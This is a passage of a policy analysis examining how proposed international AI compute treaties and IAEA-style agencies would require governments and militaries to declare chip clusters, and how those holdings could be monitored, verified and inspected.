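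There is also a gap at the start, because the training ban applies from day 0 but the first register isn't due until day 120. The ministry could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the amount allowed for one run, before its government had to disclose the cluster. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a staged alternative that would start with the biggest sites, covering those above 100,000 chips within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This cluster would be too small for either stage. Appendix D of the later agreement has a faster timetable, in which authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 chips by day 10, but Article V doesn't include that deadline.

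Once the agreement took effect, the ministry could not avoid the register by dividing its chips among 125 sites with 16 each, because Article V forbids a Party to break up clusters to evade the duty. A state that divided its chips before joining would be in a better legal position, since each site would be within the allowance. It would gain little, however, because networking the sites to train a model together would make them one covered cluster and put the state in breach.

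### Precedents from arms control

Scher and colleagues justify the register largely by citing earlier declarations by states. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, governments listed their capital ships and tonnage and promised to notify each other of any replacements. The START I treaty of 1991 came with a classified agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

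The naval and START examples concern weapons that governments owned, so they are better precedents for declarations by a defense ministry than by a cloud company. Scher acknowledged this mismatch in his talk, noting that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while large companies do most AI work. To cover companies, the draft cites American laws that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to private industry. Government-owned compute is easier to handle in this respect than company-owned compute, because great powers have exchanged lists of their own military hardware for a century.

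The comparison with battleships and missile silos is limited because those have one obvious purpose, and a rival could often see them already. A cluster of chips may hold intelligence files, war plans and weapons designs, so its owner has more to lose from an inspection. The classified exchange under START I is probably the most useful model, because it shows that a state can share a declaration with a rival without making it public. The paper claims only that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

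The notes say that other agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities" because of the security threat they could pose. This remark comes from a passage that considers whether to require clusters to be kept away from cities in case another state attacks them, and rejects that requirement. Out of context, it could be misread as a proposal for military secrecy. The notes don't explain what military status would involve. It might mean stricter rules on location and guarding, but nothing in the passage suggests that military sites would be exempt from declaration. The book's version of the sentence has "proscribe treating", which literally means forbidding such treatment and was probably a slip for "prescribe". The later text avoids the word.

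### When state holdings enter the staged path

The authors do not expect governments to accept all this at once. Appendix C describes a gradual route, and MIRI outlines its stages.

At first, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would start tracking AI chips at home and share limited information. A government might count its own chips at this stage, but it would have no defined duty to report them to the other side.

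The two would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give notice of major training runs. Each would also periodically tell the other what the "high-consequence AI systems" under its jurisdiction can do and what hardware they use. This disclosure is the first step that, on its face, covers state holdings, because military systems are within a state's jurisdiction. The duty would be much narrower than Article V's, however. It covers only the hardware behind important systems, so a government could keep a cluster secret if it used it for something else, and each government would presumably decide which of its systems were important.

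Later the two countries would negotiate verifiable limits on training and test the inspection methods together, and only then turn the commitments into a binding agreement that others could join. The full register, including every ministry's clusters, would come in this final stage.

The US and China have gone a small way along this route. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure channel in the plan, but their published terms include no disclosure of hardware. The draft separately suggests steps that governments could take immediately, such as sharing the locations of large data centers and not building covert ones. The second step would restrain governments before any treaty existed, which matters because a covert data center would later make a rival doubt the register.

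### The book's treaty and the later agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has nearly the same chip clauses as the later agreement: the 16-chip threshold, the 120-day period, the contents of the register and the 90-day updates. The two differ mainly in who would receive the declarations. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), while the later agreement relies on the two leading AI powers.

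| | Book's treaty | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the register | ISIA | CTB, which passes it to the US and China |
| Executive Council | 15 states: the 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected | The US and China, at least initially |
| Usual way of deciding | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Monitoring of declared sites | By ISIA | By the Parties, coordinated by the CTB |
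| Approval of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days' silence, unless ISIA asks for more time | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Sharing of information on declared runs | None, unless ISIA finds a violation | With the US and China |
| Moving chips | ISIA must have the chance to observe | CTB must approve first |

The later agreement would expose the American and Chinese militaries to each other more than the book's treaty would, because it requires that China receive the Pentagon's register. Under the book's treaty, the register would go to an international staff with a duty of confidentiality. That staff would include experts from other member states, so someone could leak the register to Beijing, but doing so would breach that duty.

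Training would change even more. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft say mid-sized runs require "reporting but not approval", although ISIA could deny a run if it didn't get enough access to the data. Under the later agreement, a Chinese inspector could stop a US Army training run by withholding a signature, and an American inspector could do the same to the People's Liberation Army. Disputes would end up before a council of the same two governments. In practice, each government would probably approve the other's military runs only as long as its own were approved, and if relations soured, both might stop giving approval.

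In exchange, the later agreement requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on its own soil. Each could also veto a permanent cut in the 16-chip line. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection at an American or Chinese site over that country's objection. Defense ministries would value these powers, which may make their governments more willing to sign. But the powers also give each country less assurance about the sites in the other that it would most want to see.

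The book's notes already mention an alternative that would begin with only the US and China, and suggest that such a narrow arrangement could satisfy both countries while reducing their autonomy the least. MIRI gives a similar reason for the later design: these two countries lead the world in AI by a wide margin.

The later text is also less blunt about how a register of locations could be used. The book's treaty supports consolidation with the example of Iran, which had agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two designated sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The later agreement drops that example from its case for consolidation and describes concentrated chips as easier to "surveil and disable". The substance has hardly changed. Article XII still allows military action against a violator as a last resort, so under either version the register of clusters could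 also serve as a list of targets.

Third countries lose the most from the change. France, for example, would have a permanent seat on the book's council and one vote in fifteen. Under the later agreement, it would declare its army's clusters to a body directed by the United States and China, and its defense ministry would need both countries' approval to train a model above 10²² FLOP. France would have no vote on the council and no veto. It could refuse to join, but non-Parties may not buy AI chips from members without special authorization, and a French military program above the limits could still face the protective measures in Article XII.

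## Checking what a government says about its own sites

A government could probably catch a company that left 500 chips off its declaration. It could go through the seller's records, question the technicians who installed the cooling, or send police to the building. Scher and colleagues list eleven tools for locating chips in Appendix D of their draft agreement, from compulsory reporting to sting operations. But a government that wanted to hide its defense ministry's chips would not want to use these tools, and the drafters recognize that a country might "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts".

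Other states have to find out what a government's declared chips are doing and whether it has chips it didn't declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating state would try to get past that one. The compute-cap treaty leaves the details to a protocol that the Parties would negotiate later. The MIRI agreement covers declared sites in Article VII and the search for undeclared ones in Article X.

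### Continuous monitoring and the power-off rule

Under Article VII, Parties accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use in their declared clusters. The CTB, the agreement's technical body, chooses the methods. It can post inspectors in the building, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. It can also require the operator to declare what the chips ran, then have some of that work rerun to check the declaration.

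The article also allows monitoring hardware on the chips, including a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it couldn't verify compliance. Since the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use the switch alone on the other's military computers, though together they could use it on those of another country, such as France.

The monitoring is meant only to make sure that nobody uses the chips for banned activities such as large training runs. The CTB may limit the speed of the connections between chips so that a cluster can run AI models but not train them, since training needs faster connections. It may also limit how fast the chips calculate or which number formats they use. Limits on number formats could suit a weapons laboratory. Nuclear simulations, unlike AI training, rely heavily on 64-bit numbers, so the laboratory could give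 up fast, low-precision arithmetic and still run its simulations.

If the CTB still can't get enough assurance about a cluster, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that it stays off. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to need people on site at first, because today's chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until the technology improves, the defense ministry with 2,000 H100s from the earlier example would probably have to either accept foreign inspectors on its base or leave the chips switched off.

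Inspectors can easily check that a cluster is idle if it would draw 2.6 megawatts when running. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the last resort that makes declared sites manageable, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. The paper covers only technical feasibility and sets aside sovereignty, but an army would object on sovereignty grounds because it could hardly rely on computers that a foreign body might order it to turn off.

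Article VII doesn't exempt sensitive sites from the power-off rule. However, each member of the Executive Council can veto CTB decisions, so the United States and China, unlike other Parties, could presumably keep their own military clusters running after the CTB had found the evidence insufficient.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Paragraph 5 of Article VII requires the CTB to vary its approach between clusters, considering how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A more sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security during their visits.

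The drafters' main reason for less invasive checks is political. They expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which exceed the 16-chip threshold even though their work has nothing to do with AI. Lighter checks would make the agreement easier for them to accept. But Scher and colleagues insist that someone still verify that these sites aren't doing dangerous AI work. The council members would work with the agencies, through the CTB, to get the information needed while protecting secrets. The drafters also admit that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if Parties see them as unfair.

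There is good reason to worry that a hospital with 20 chips could have a foreign inspector in its server room while an intelligence agency with 2,000 has only sensors. Smaller states might also suspect that the United States and China would arrange more lenient treatment for their own agencies than for anyone else's.

The paragraph doesn't specify who decides whether a site is sensitive. If each government decided for itself, it could claim lighter checks for any building it liked. If the CTB decided, the government would have to tell it why the site was sensitive, and the CTB must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.

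The two criteria can also conflict, and Paragraph 5 doesn't rank them. Both support lighter checks in the drafters' example, a military data center that does no AI work. An agency that uses large AI models to read intercepted messages is a harder case. Its cluster is very sensitive, which supports lighter checks, but it is certainly used for AI, which supports stricter ones.

The drafters have precedents for replacing people with instruments. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the site, but they couldn't enter the vehicles or the plant. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to read it. Inspectors outside a data center could similarly measure its power, heat and network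 traffic, but Scher and colleagues think this would give only some clues about what the chips were doing. Unlike a missile, which has to leave the factory through the gate, a training run can happen entirely inside the building.

### Instruments that would protect secrets

Paragraph 5 therefore depends on instruments that can show what chips are doing without revealing a government's secrets. Two large studies in 2025 examined whether such instruments are possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover even that. It found very few methods that would work at sites doing such work, because a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also make itself less secure.

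Their solution is to separate recording from testing:

1. While a data center works, trusted hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment" to the code and data. This is a short string that doesn't reveal the material but would no longer match if someone changed it.
2. The government later takes the actual code and data to a neutral data center that both sides built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments and test whether the work broke the rules.
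4. The other side receives the result of the test and never sees the material.

Under this system, a Chinese inspector could learn that an American intelligence agency had stayed within the training limit without seeing its files. However, the agency would have to let those files into a building it shared with China. Harack and colleagues say further research is needed to design a neutral data center that could keep such material safe from everyone. This may be the hardest part for the most secret sites, since a single leak could do more damage than the agency thinks the treaty is worth.

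One way to produce the commitments is confidential computing, which isolates code and data inside a chip so that even the chip's owner can't read them. Some leading AI chips already have it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the feature as needing research and development before regulators or treaty bodies could depend on it. It also cited a finding that existing versions didn't support work spread across several chips, which any large training run requires.

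The other way is to record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that would fingerprint and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. If the government could later show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic, inspectors could conclude that the cluster hadn't done anything else. They would still need a separate test, perhaps in the neutral data center, to find out whether the declared work was allowed.

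Sensors could provide an independent check on the amount of computing. Baker and colleagues describe meters that would measure, for example, the chips' power use. Analysts would estimate the total computation from the readings and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. This should appeal to an army because a power meter doesn't copy files. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) described measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 during training, use of finished models and non-AI work. Some recordings included training hidden inside a different kind of declared task. This is the right problem to study, but the defense ministry in the example has 2,000 chips, and a treaty would need the method to work on all of them together.

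Measurements like these are also imprecise, so they work best for large clusters. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips over several months. A ministry with 50 chips would have to declare them under the MIRI agreement, but sensors might not reliably detect a small violation. The CTB would probably need to send an inspector or have the chips switched off.

### Which methods are ready

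The table combines estimates from Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues and Scher and colleagues.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present and whether they are running | Available now, but intrusive |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whether a government is hiding chips or training runs | Available now; reliability uncertain |
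| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Needs development; devices perhaps within months |
| Recording of network traffic | Whether declared work accounts for all activity | Needs development; devices perhaps within months |
| Confidential computing | Whether secret code and data pass an agreed test | On some chips now; not yet secure enough |
| New security features on chips | Exactly what each chip ran | Two to five years to develop, then time to produce or retrofit chips |

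The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers on chips secure enough to resist a capable state. Scher and colleagues used the same estimate over a year later and didn't shorten it, as they knew of no significant progress. They thought engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two more years if authorities were already tracking them.

Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers might design, build and deploy sensors and network recorders in as little as several months of focused work, but they also say that the cost and time needed to record network traffic at scale are unknown. For rules on data centers as a whole, they conclude that states could not verify compliance today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. A treaty on data centers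 is therefore more realistic than one on the computers inside drones or missiles.

*AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argued again that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Together, the studies support that as a goal for the next few years. But if the MIRI agreement took effect now, there would be few instruments to offer an intelligence agency under paragraph 5 in place of inspectors.

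Governments could make later inspections easier without waiting for any of this technology. Harack and colleagues advise them not to put AI data centers beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing that equipment. This complements the MIRI agreement's request to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Harack and colleagues also suggest research on portable data centers that armies could keep at undisclosed locations while still allowing others to monitor them. This would reduce the risk that an enemy uses a declaration to choose targets, but the location and access rules in Article V of the MIRI agreement would not allow such data centers.

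### How Article X looks for undeclared sites

Instruments are useful only at known sites. Under Article X of the MIRI agreement, each Party uses its own satellites and other national technical means to monitor the others. Each Party also promises not to interfere with the others' monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. A division of the CTB collects the information that Parties choose to share.

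The CTB would have no intelligence service. Scher and colleagues argue that creating one would be unprecedented and probably unnecessary, since governments already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence projects. In practice, most Parties would depend on what the United States and China found. Both countries would run independent verification and receive all the CTB's information unfiltered, including inspector and sensor reports from each other's bases.

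If a Party suspects that another government's air force has an undeclared data center, it can raise the matter under Article XI. The accused government then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Party can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. It must support the request with credible information about dangerous AI activities.

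If the council approves, the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, the other side can watch the site, and officials from a Party can inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting Party and the inspected Party must both approve the team's members. The team may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. No Party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

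Article X has no exemption for military sites. Inspectors could quickly establish whether the building was a data center and roughly how many chips it held, because racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. Finding out what the chips had been used for would be harder, since nobody would have monitored an undeclared site beforehand. But any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't need to prove that anyone had trained a model there.

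The main weakness is that the United States and China can each block inspections at home. Baker and colleagues note that others could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be difficult to apply here because the council's rules allow an American or Chinese veto. The other government would still draw its own conclusions, and might respond by vetoing inspections of its own bases.

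### How small a cluster outsiders could find

Someone has to suspect a particular site before anyone can request an inspection. The table combines the estimates in the notes to Article V with the calculations and timetable in Appendix D.

| H100-equivalents | How hard the site is to find | Time needed to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban | When authorities should be monitoring clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
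| 100,000 | Easy | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V, because Appendix D allows two years to find the smallest clusters that governments must declare. A state could miss the legal deadline without intending to cheat, and for much of the first two years other Parties might be unable to tell an honest omission from a deliberate one.

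*How to Catch a GPU* explains why satellites can detect clusters only down to roughly 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where such equipment is unusual. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips is harder to pick out because it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

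The evidence for this limit is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret tools and several sources, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The analysis couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone deliberately concealed them, although it describes the larger ones as difficult to conceal.

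At 2.6 megawatts, the defense ministry's 2,000 H100s fall below the satellite limit. Electricity records would narrow the search only a little. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government would also usually need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and the accused government could influence the utility.

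Sales records are more promising because they don't depend on what a building looks like. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace many of the rest. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 500 clusters like the defense ministry's. China's holdings would be especially hard to check this way because of smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

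If the agreement worked as intended, hidden clusters would become less of a problem over time. Article VI would track every new chip from the factory, so a hidden cluster could contain only older ones. AI chips usually last a few years, so the untracked chips would gradually wear out or become outdated. Uncertainty would be greatest at the beginning, when governments would also have the least experience of working together.

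### Whistleblowers inside government programs

Finding clusters too small for satellites to detect depends heavily on people reporting them. Appendix D rates whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, and as less useful for a government's search of its own territory. The drafters are thinking of places such as military facilities, where foreign intelligence services may learn little. They argue that even a tightly compartmentalized state project needs many people, some of whom may fear superintelligence.

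The two verification studies differ on how far to trust methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide a separate check on the whole agreement. They also warn that whistleblowing's effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues consider methods based on people useful alongside others but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Harack and colleagues' caution seems right for military and intelligence sites, where agencies select staff for discretion and a cluster of 2,000 chips may need only a small team.

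Article X tries to encourage insiders to report violations by protecting them much more strongly than the compute-cap treaty does. It covers public officials, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as family members and close associates at risk. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and any nondisclosure agreement that forbids such reports is void. Taken literally, this would require a government to set aside its secrecy laws for an intelligence officer who revealed an undeclared cluster.

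If the government punished the officer anyway, that would be a further violation, but the Executive Council would have to rule on it by consensus, so an American or Chinese officer would need their own government to agree that it had broken the rules. Asylum would probably protect them better, and Article X requires Parties to offer it to whistleblowers and their families, along with travel documents and safe transit. An American officer could in theory take refuge in China, carrying many secrets unrelated to AI. Intelligence agencies might find that harder to accept than sensors in their data centers. The drafters considered cash rewards but left them out, noting that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

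## Agencies modeled on the IAEA: which states' own holdings would be inspected

The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them, so people who want outsiders to check AI development often take it as their model. But the agency treats governments unequally. It can inspect nearly all the nuclear material in Japan or Brazil, whoever owns it, while the United States and China decide which of their sites it may visit and exclude their weapons programs from inspection. An "IAEA for AI" might therefore require a defense ministry to declare its chips or exempt it, depending on which of the agency's rules the drafters copy and which states they apply them to.

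### Two sets of rules for nuclear material

The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the template for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. Such a state accepts safeguards on all uranium, thorium and plutonium "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Because the clause is based on jurisdiction, it covers a ministry's research reactor as well as a private utility's power station. By May 2023, 182 states had agreements of this kind, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

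The state counts its own holdings through a national accounting system, and inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. The template also gives governments some protection for their secrets. A state can object to a particular inspector, and it can require inspectors to study a sensitive design on its premises instead of sending them a copy. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other states, although its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can see the information it needs to do its job. MIRI's later agreement is much less protective, since it would give the United States and China everything the inspectors found.

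A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium from safeguards. The agency's rule of thumb is that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms. The 16-chip threshold in the MIRI drafts similarly exempts small clusters, but unlike a fixed quantity of plutonium, an exempt cluster adds to the total computation it has performed every day that it runs.

The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Unlike the treaty's other members, they do not have to accept any safeguards. All five have instead signed "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency picks which of them to inspect (IAEA 2021). The state can also remove facilities from its list. Under the agreement published by the UK government (2018),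 Britain may do so at any time "for national security reasons", as long as it gives the agency advance notice.

These offers were never meant to check the five states' weapons programs. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation traces the American offer to 1967, when Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a treaty that put safeguards only on states without nuclear weapons. They feared that safeguards would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. Opening some American civilian plants to inspection answered that complaint without giving inspectors access to warheads. The agency still applies safeguards in all five countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but the Arms Control Association, a US nonprofit, describes them as covering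 civilian material and sites.

An AI agency that copied the voluntary offer would probably get the same result. If the US government listed some of Google's data centers for inspection, French companies might feel that the rules were fairer, but the French government would learn nothing about the Pentagon's chips.

### Paragraph 14: military use without inspectors

Even a state with no nuclear weapons can take material out of safeguards for some military purposes. The NPT forbids it to build nuclear explosives, but doesn't forbid every military use of nuclear energy. The usual example is fuel for a submarine's reactor, although the INFCIRC/153 template never mentions submarines. Paragraph 14 sets out the procedure:

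1. The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it has not already promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
2. It promises not to make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
3. The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.
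4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It doesn't approve the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it. No state had used the procedure when Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, opened talks with the IAEA about such arrangements.

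If paragraph 14 were applied to AI, a defense ministry with 2,000 H100s would report the number and type of its chips and promise not to train a forbidden model with them, but it would keep inspectors out for as long as the military work lasted. Other states would know how much computing power the ministry had, which is more than they would learn under a voluntary offer or a treaty that did not cover armies.

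Paragraph 14 depends on diverted uranium being missing from a state's stock. If a navy used some of its reactor fuel for a bomb, that fuel would be missing when inspectors accounted for the rest, after allowing for what the reactor had burned. A chip used to train a forbidden model would still be there afterwards. On MIRI's assumptions, 2,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, and the ministry could then return them all to civilian use with their serial numbers intact. Drafters who wanted a similar rule for AI would have to require a monitoring instrument to keep running in the building, such as the network recorders that researchers are developing, and persuade the army that it would not reveal secrets.

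### The chemical weapons alternative

The Chemical Weapons Convention holds all its Parties to the same rules. Each Party declares its own stockpile and any production site it has had since 1946, and international inspectors then watch it destroy both. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

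The convention also covers military work that remains legal. Armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, so a Party may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for protective, medical and research purposes. It must declare the laboratory that makes them for protective purposes and let inspectors in. An AI treaty could treat defensive research the same way, allowing a fixed amount of computing power at a declared military site. This would be stricter than paragraph 14, because inspections would continue at the site.

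Even so, declaring chips would create a longer-lasting military risk than declaring chemical weapons did. Governments were about to destroy the nerve gas they listed, so the lists soon lost their military value. They would go on depending on the chips they declared, and a rival could use the locations for years.

The table applies each rule to three clusters in the same country.

| Rule | A company's 50,000 chips | A state university's 5,000 chips | The army's 2,000 chips |
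|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | Declared and open to inspection | Declared and open to inspection | Declared and open to inspection, unless the state claims a permitted military use |
| Paragraph 14 | Not available for civilian work | Not available for civilian work | Number and type reported; no inspection during the military use |
| Voluntary offer | Inspected only if the state lists the site and the agency picks it | Same as for the company | Left off the list |
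| Chemical Weapons Convention | Reported under the rules for industry | Reported under the rules for industry | Declared and open to inspection |

Copying the NPT would also mean deciding which states get the easier terms. Its 1967 cutoff favored countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might instead recognize states where someone had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date. If the size threshold were high enough, only the United States and China might qualify. Britain and France, whose warheads the IAEA does not inspect, would then have to account for their militaries' chips. Any such cutoff would give governments a reason to train a very large model before the date.

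### Government projects in two proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, does not specify which of these rules they had in mind. It suggests that "any effort" above a threshold of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. The post does not mention armed forces.

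Read literally, "any effort" includes a government's. The post's reason for wanting the agency supports that reading, because superintelligence might pose an existential risk, and that risk would be no smaller if an army built the system. The post also anticipates that governments might become developers. One of its ideas for coordination is a joint project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts would join, and nothing in the post exempts that project from inspection. The agency would leave some matters to individual countries, and a defense ministry might claim that its own systems were one of them. But the post's example of such a matter is rules on what an AI may say, which has little to do with who may build a superintelligence.

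Some evidence supports a narrower reading. The post describes two steps towards the agency, in which companies would first adopt parts of its rules voluntarily and individual countries would then put them into effect. Neither step requires a government to open its own laboratories. The White House accord of September 2026, in which OpenAI and five other companies promised to bring in outside auditors, looks much like the first step.

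Even on the broad reading, OpenAI proposed inspecting projects and did not propose a general duty to declare hardware. The post says that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way", but it doesn't specify who would report what. A ministry that used its 2,000 H100s only to run finished models might have no obligations to the agency.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out the comparison in much more detail. The paper proposed an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help to share the benefits of AI. It would monitor firms and facilities such as chip clusters, unlike the body in Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), which would certify how well each state regulates civilian AI. Inspections would begin only after years of shared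 testing and remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might check just a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

A second agreement, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency leverage by stopping members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that didn't meet the agency's standards. The NPT has a similar rule: states may not export nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material. Belfield expects the chip ban to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so no country could stockpile enough to ignore it.

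One reason Belfield gives for monitoring is that states want to know that others aren't cheating and that careless development abroad doesn't threaten their own security. That reason applies to governments as much as to companies. But he sets no rule for military clusters, and two features of the design make it likely that many would escape. First, Belfield is concerned with training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP and above, a threshold he expects to rise. On MIRI's assumptions, the ministry's 2,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach even the starting figure. Second, the penalty is loss of access to chips. This would hurt Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, but the United States and its allies would organize the ban, so it could hardly be used against the Pentagon.

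Belfield does put one government project under inspection. The last of his four institutions is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would train frontier models together. The agency "could oversee" this partnership and the transfer of finished models to licensed organizations in member countries. He compares this to the IAEA monitoring enriched uranium as it moves from a central plant to power stations.

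Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China, so at first the partnership's own members would be checking it. China would have to wait for a later stage, when adversaries might negotiate arms-control agreements and the partnership might become the main site for inspections. He argues that a joint project would suit this purpose better than a purely American one, because the partners would have to tell each other when a training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of that information with China. That seems right about the project itself, but China would still want to know what the US armed forces were running elsewhere.

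Belfield's plan assumes that companies will keep doing most AI development, since it focuses on five to ten of the largest. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) accept that firms are easier to regulate than states, because governments can fine companies but can themselves break treaties. They therefore warn that it would be dangerous, "perhaps even naive", to build a system on the expectation that states won't become major developers.

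### MAGIC and its exempt laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would run the world's only laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that could outperform people at most valuable work. To prevent anyone else from building advanced AI, its members would ban all other training runs above a threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the compute-cap treaty.

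The ban makes "any advanced AI development outside of MAGIC illegal", which on its face includes development by an army, but the enforcement plan doesn't cover an army that uses its own data center. Members would order cloud-computing providers, which rent out data centers, to block large training runs within the members' jurisdictions. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track their customers' jobs. An army with its own data center has no outside provider to track its jobs, and its commanders could hardly serve as an independent check.

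The paper makes member states responsible for "mutual verification" of the ban and compares this to IAEA-style inspections that might require access to data centers. It doesn't specify whether these would include military data centers. But it also leaves aside political feasibility and the specific rules needed for enforcement, so the omission isn't evidence that military sites were meant to be exempt.

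They argue for a single laboratory partly because a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, so an audit of the finished system could come too late. Somebody has to supervise the run as it happens and be able to stop it, which is easier at one site than at many.

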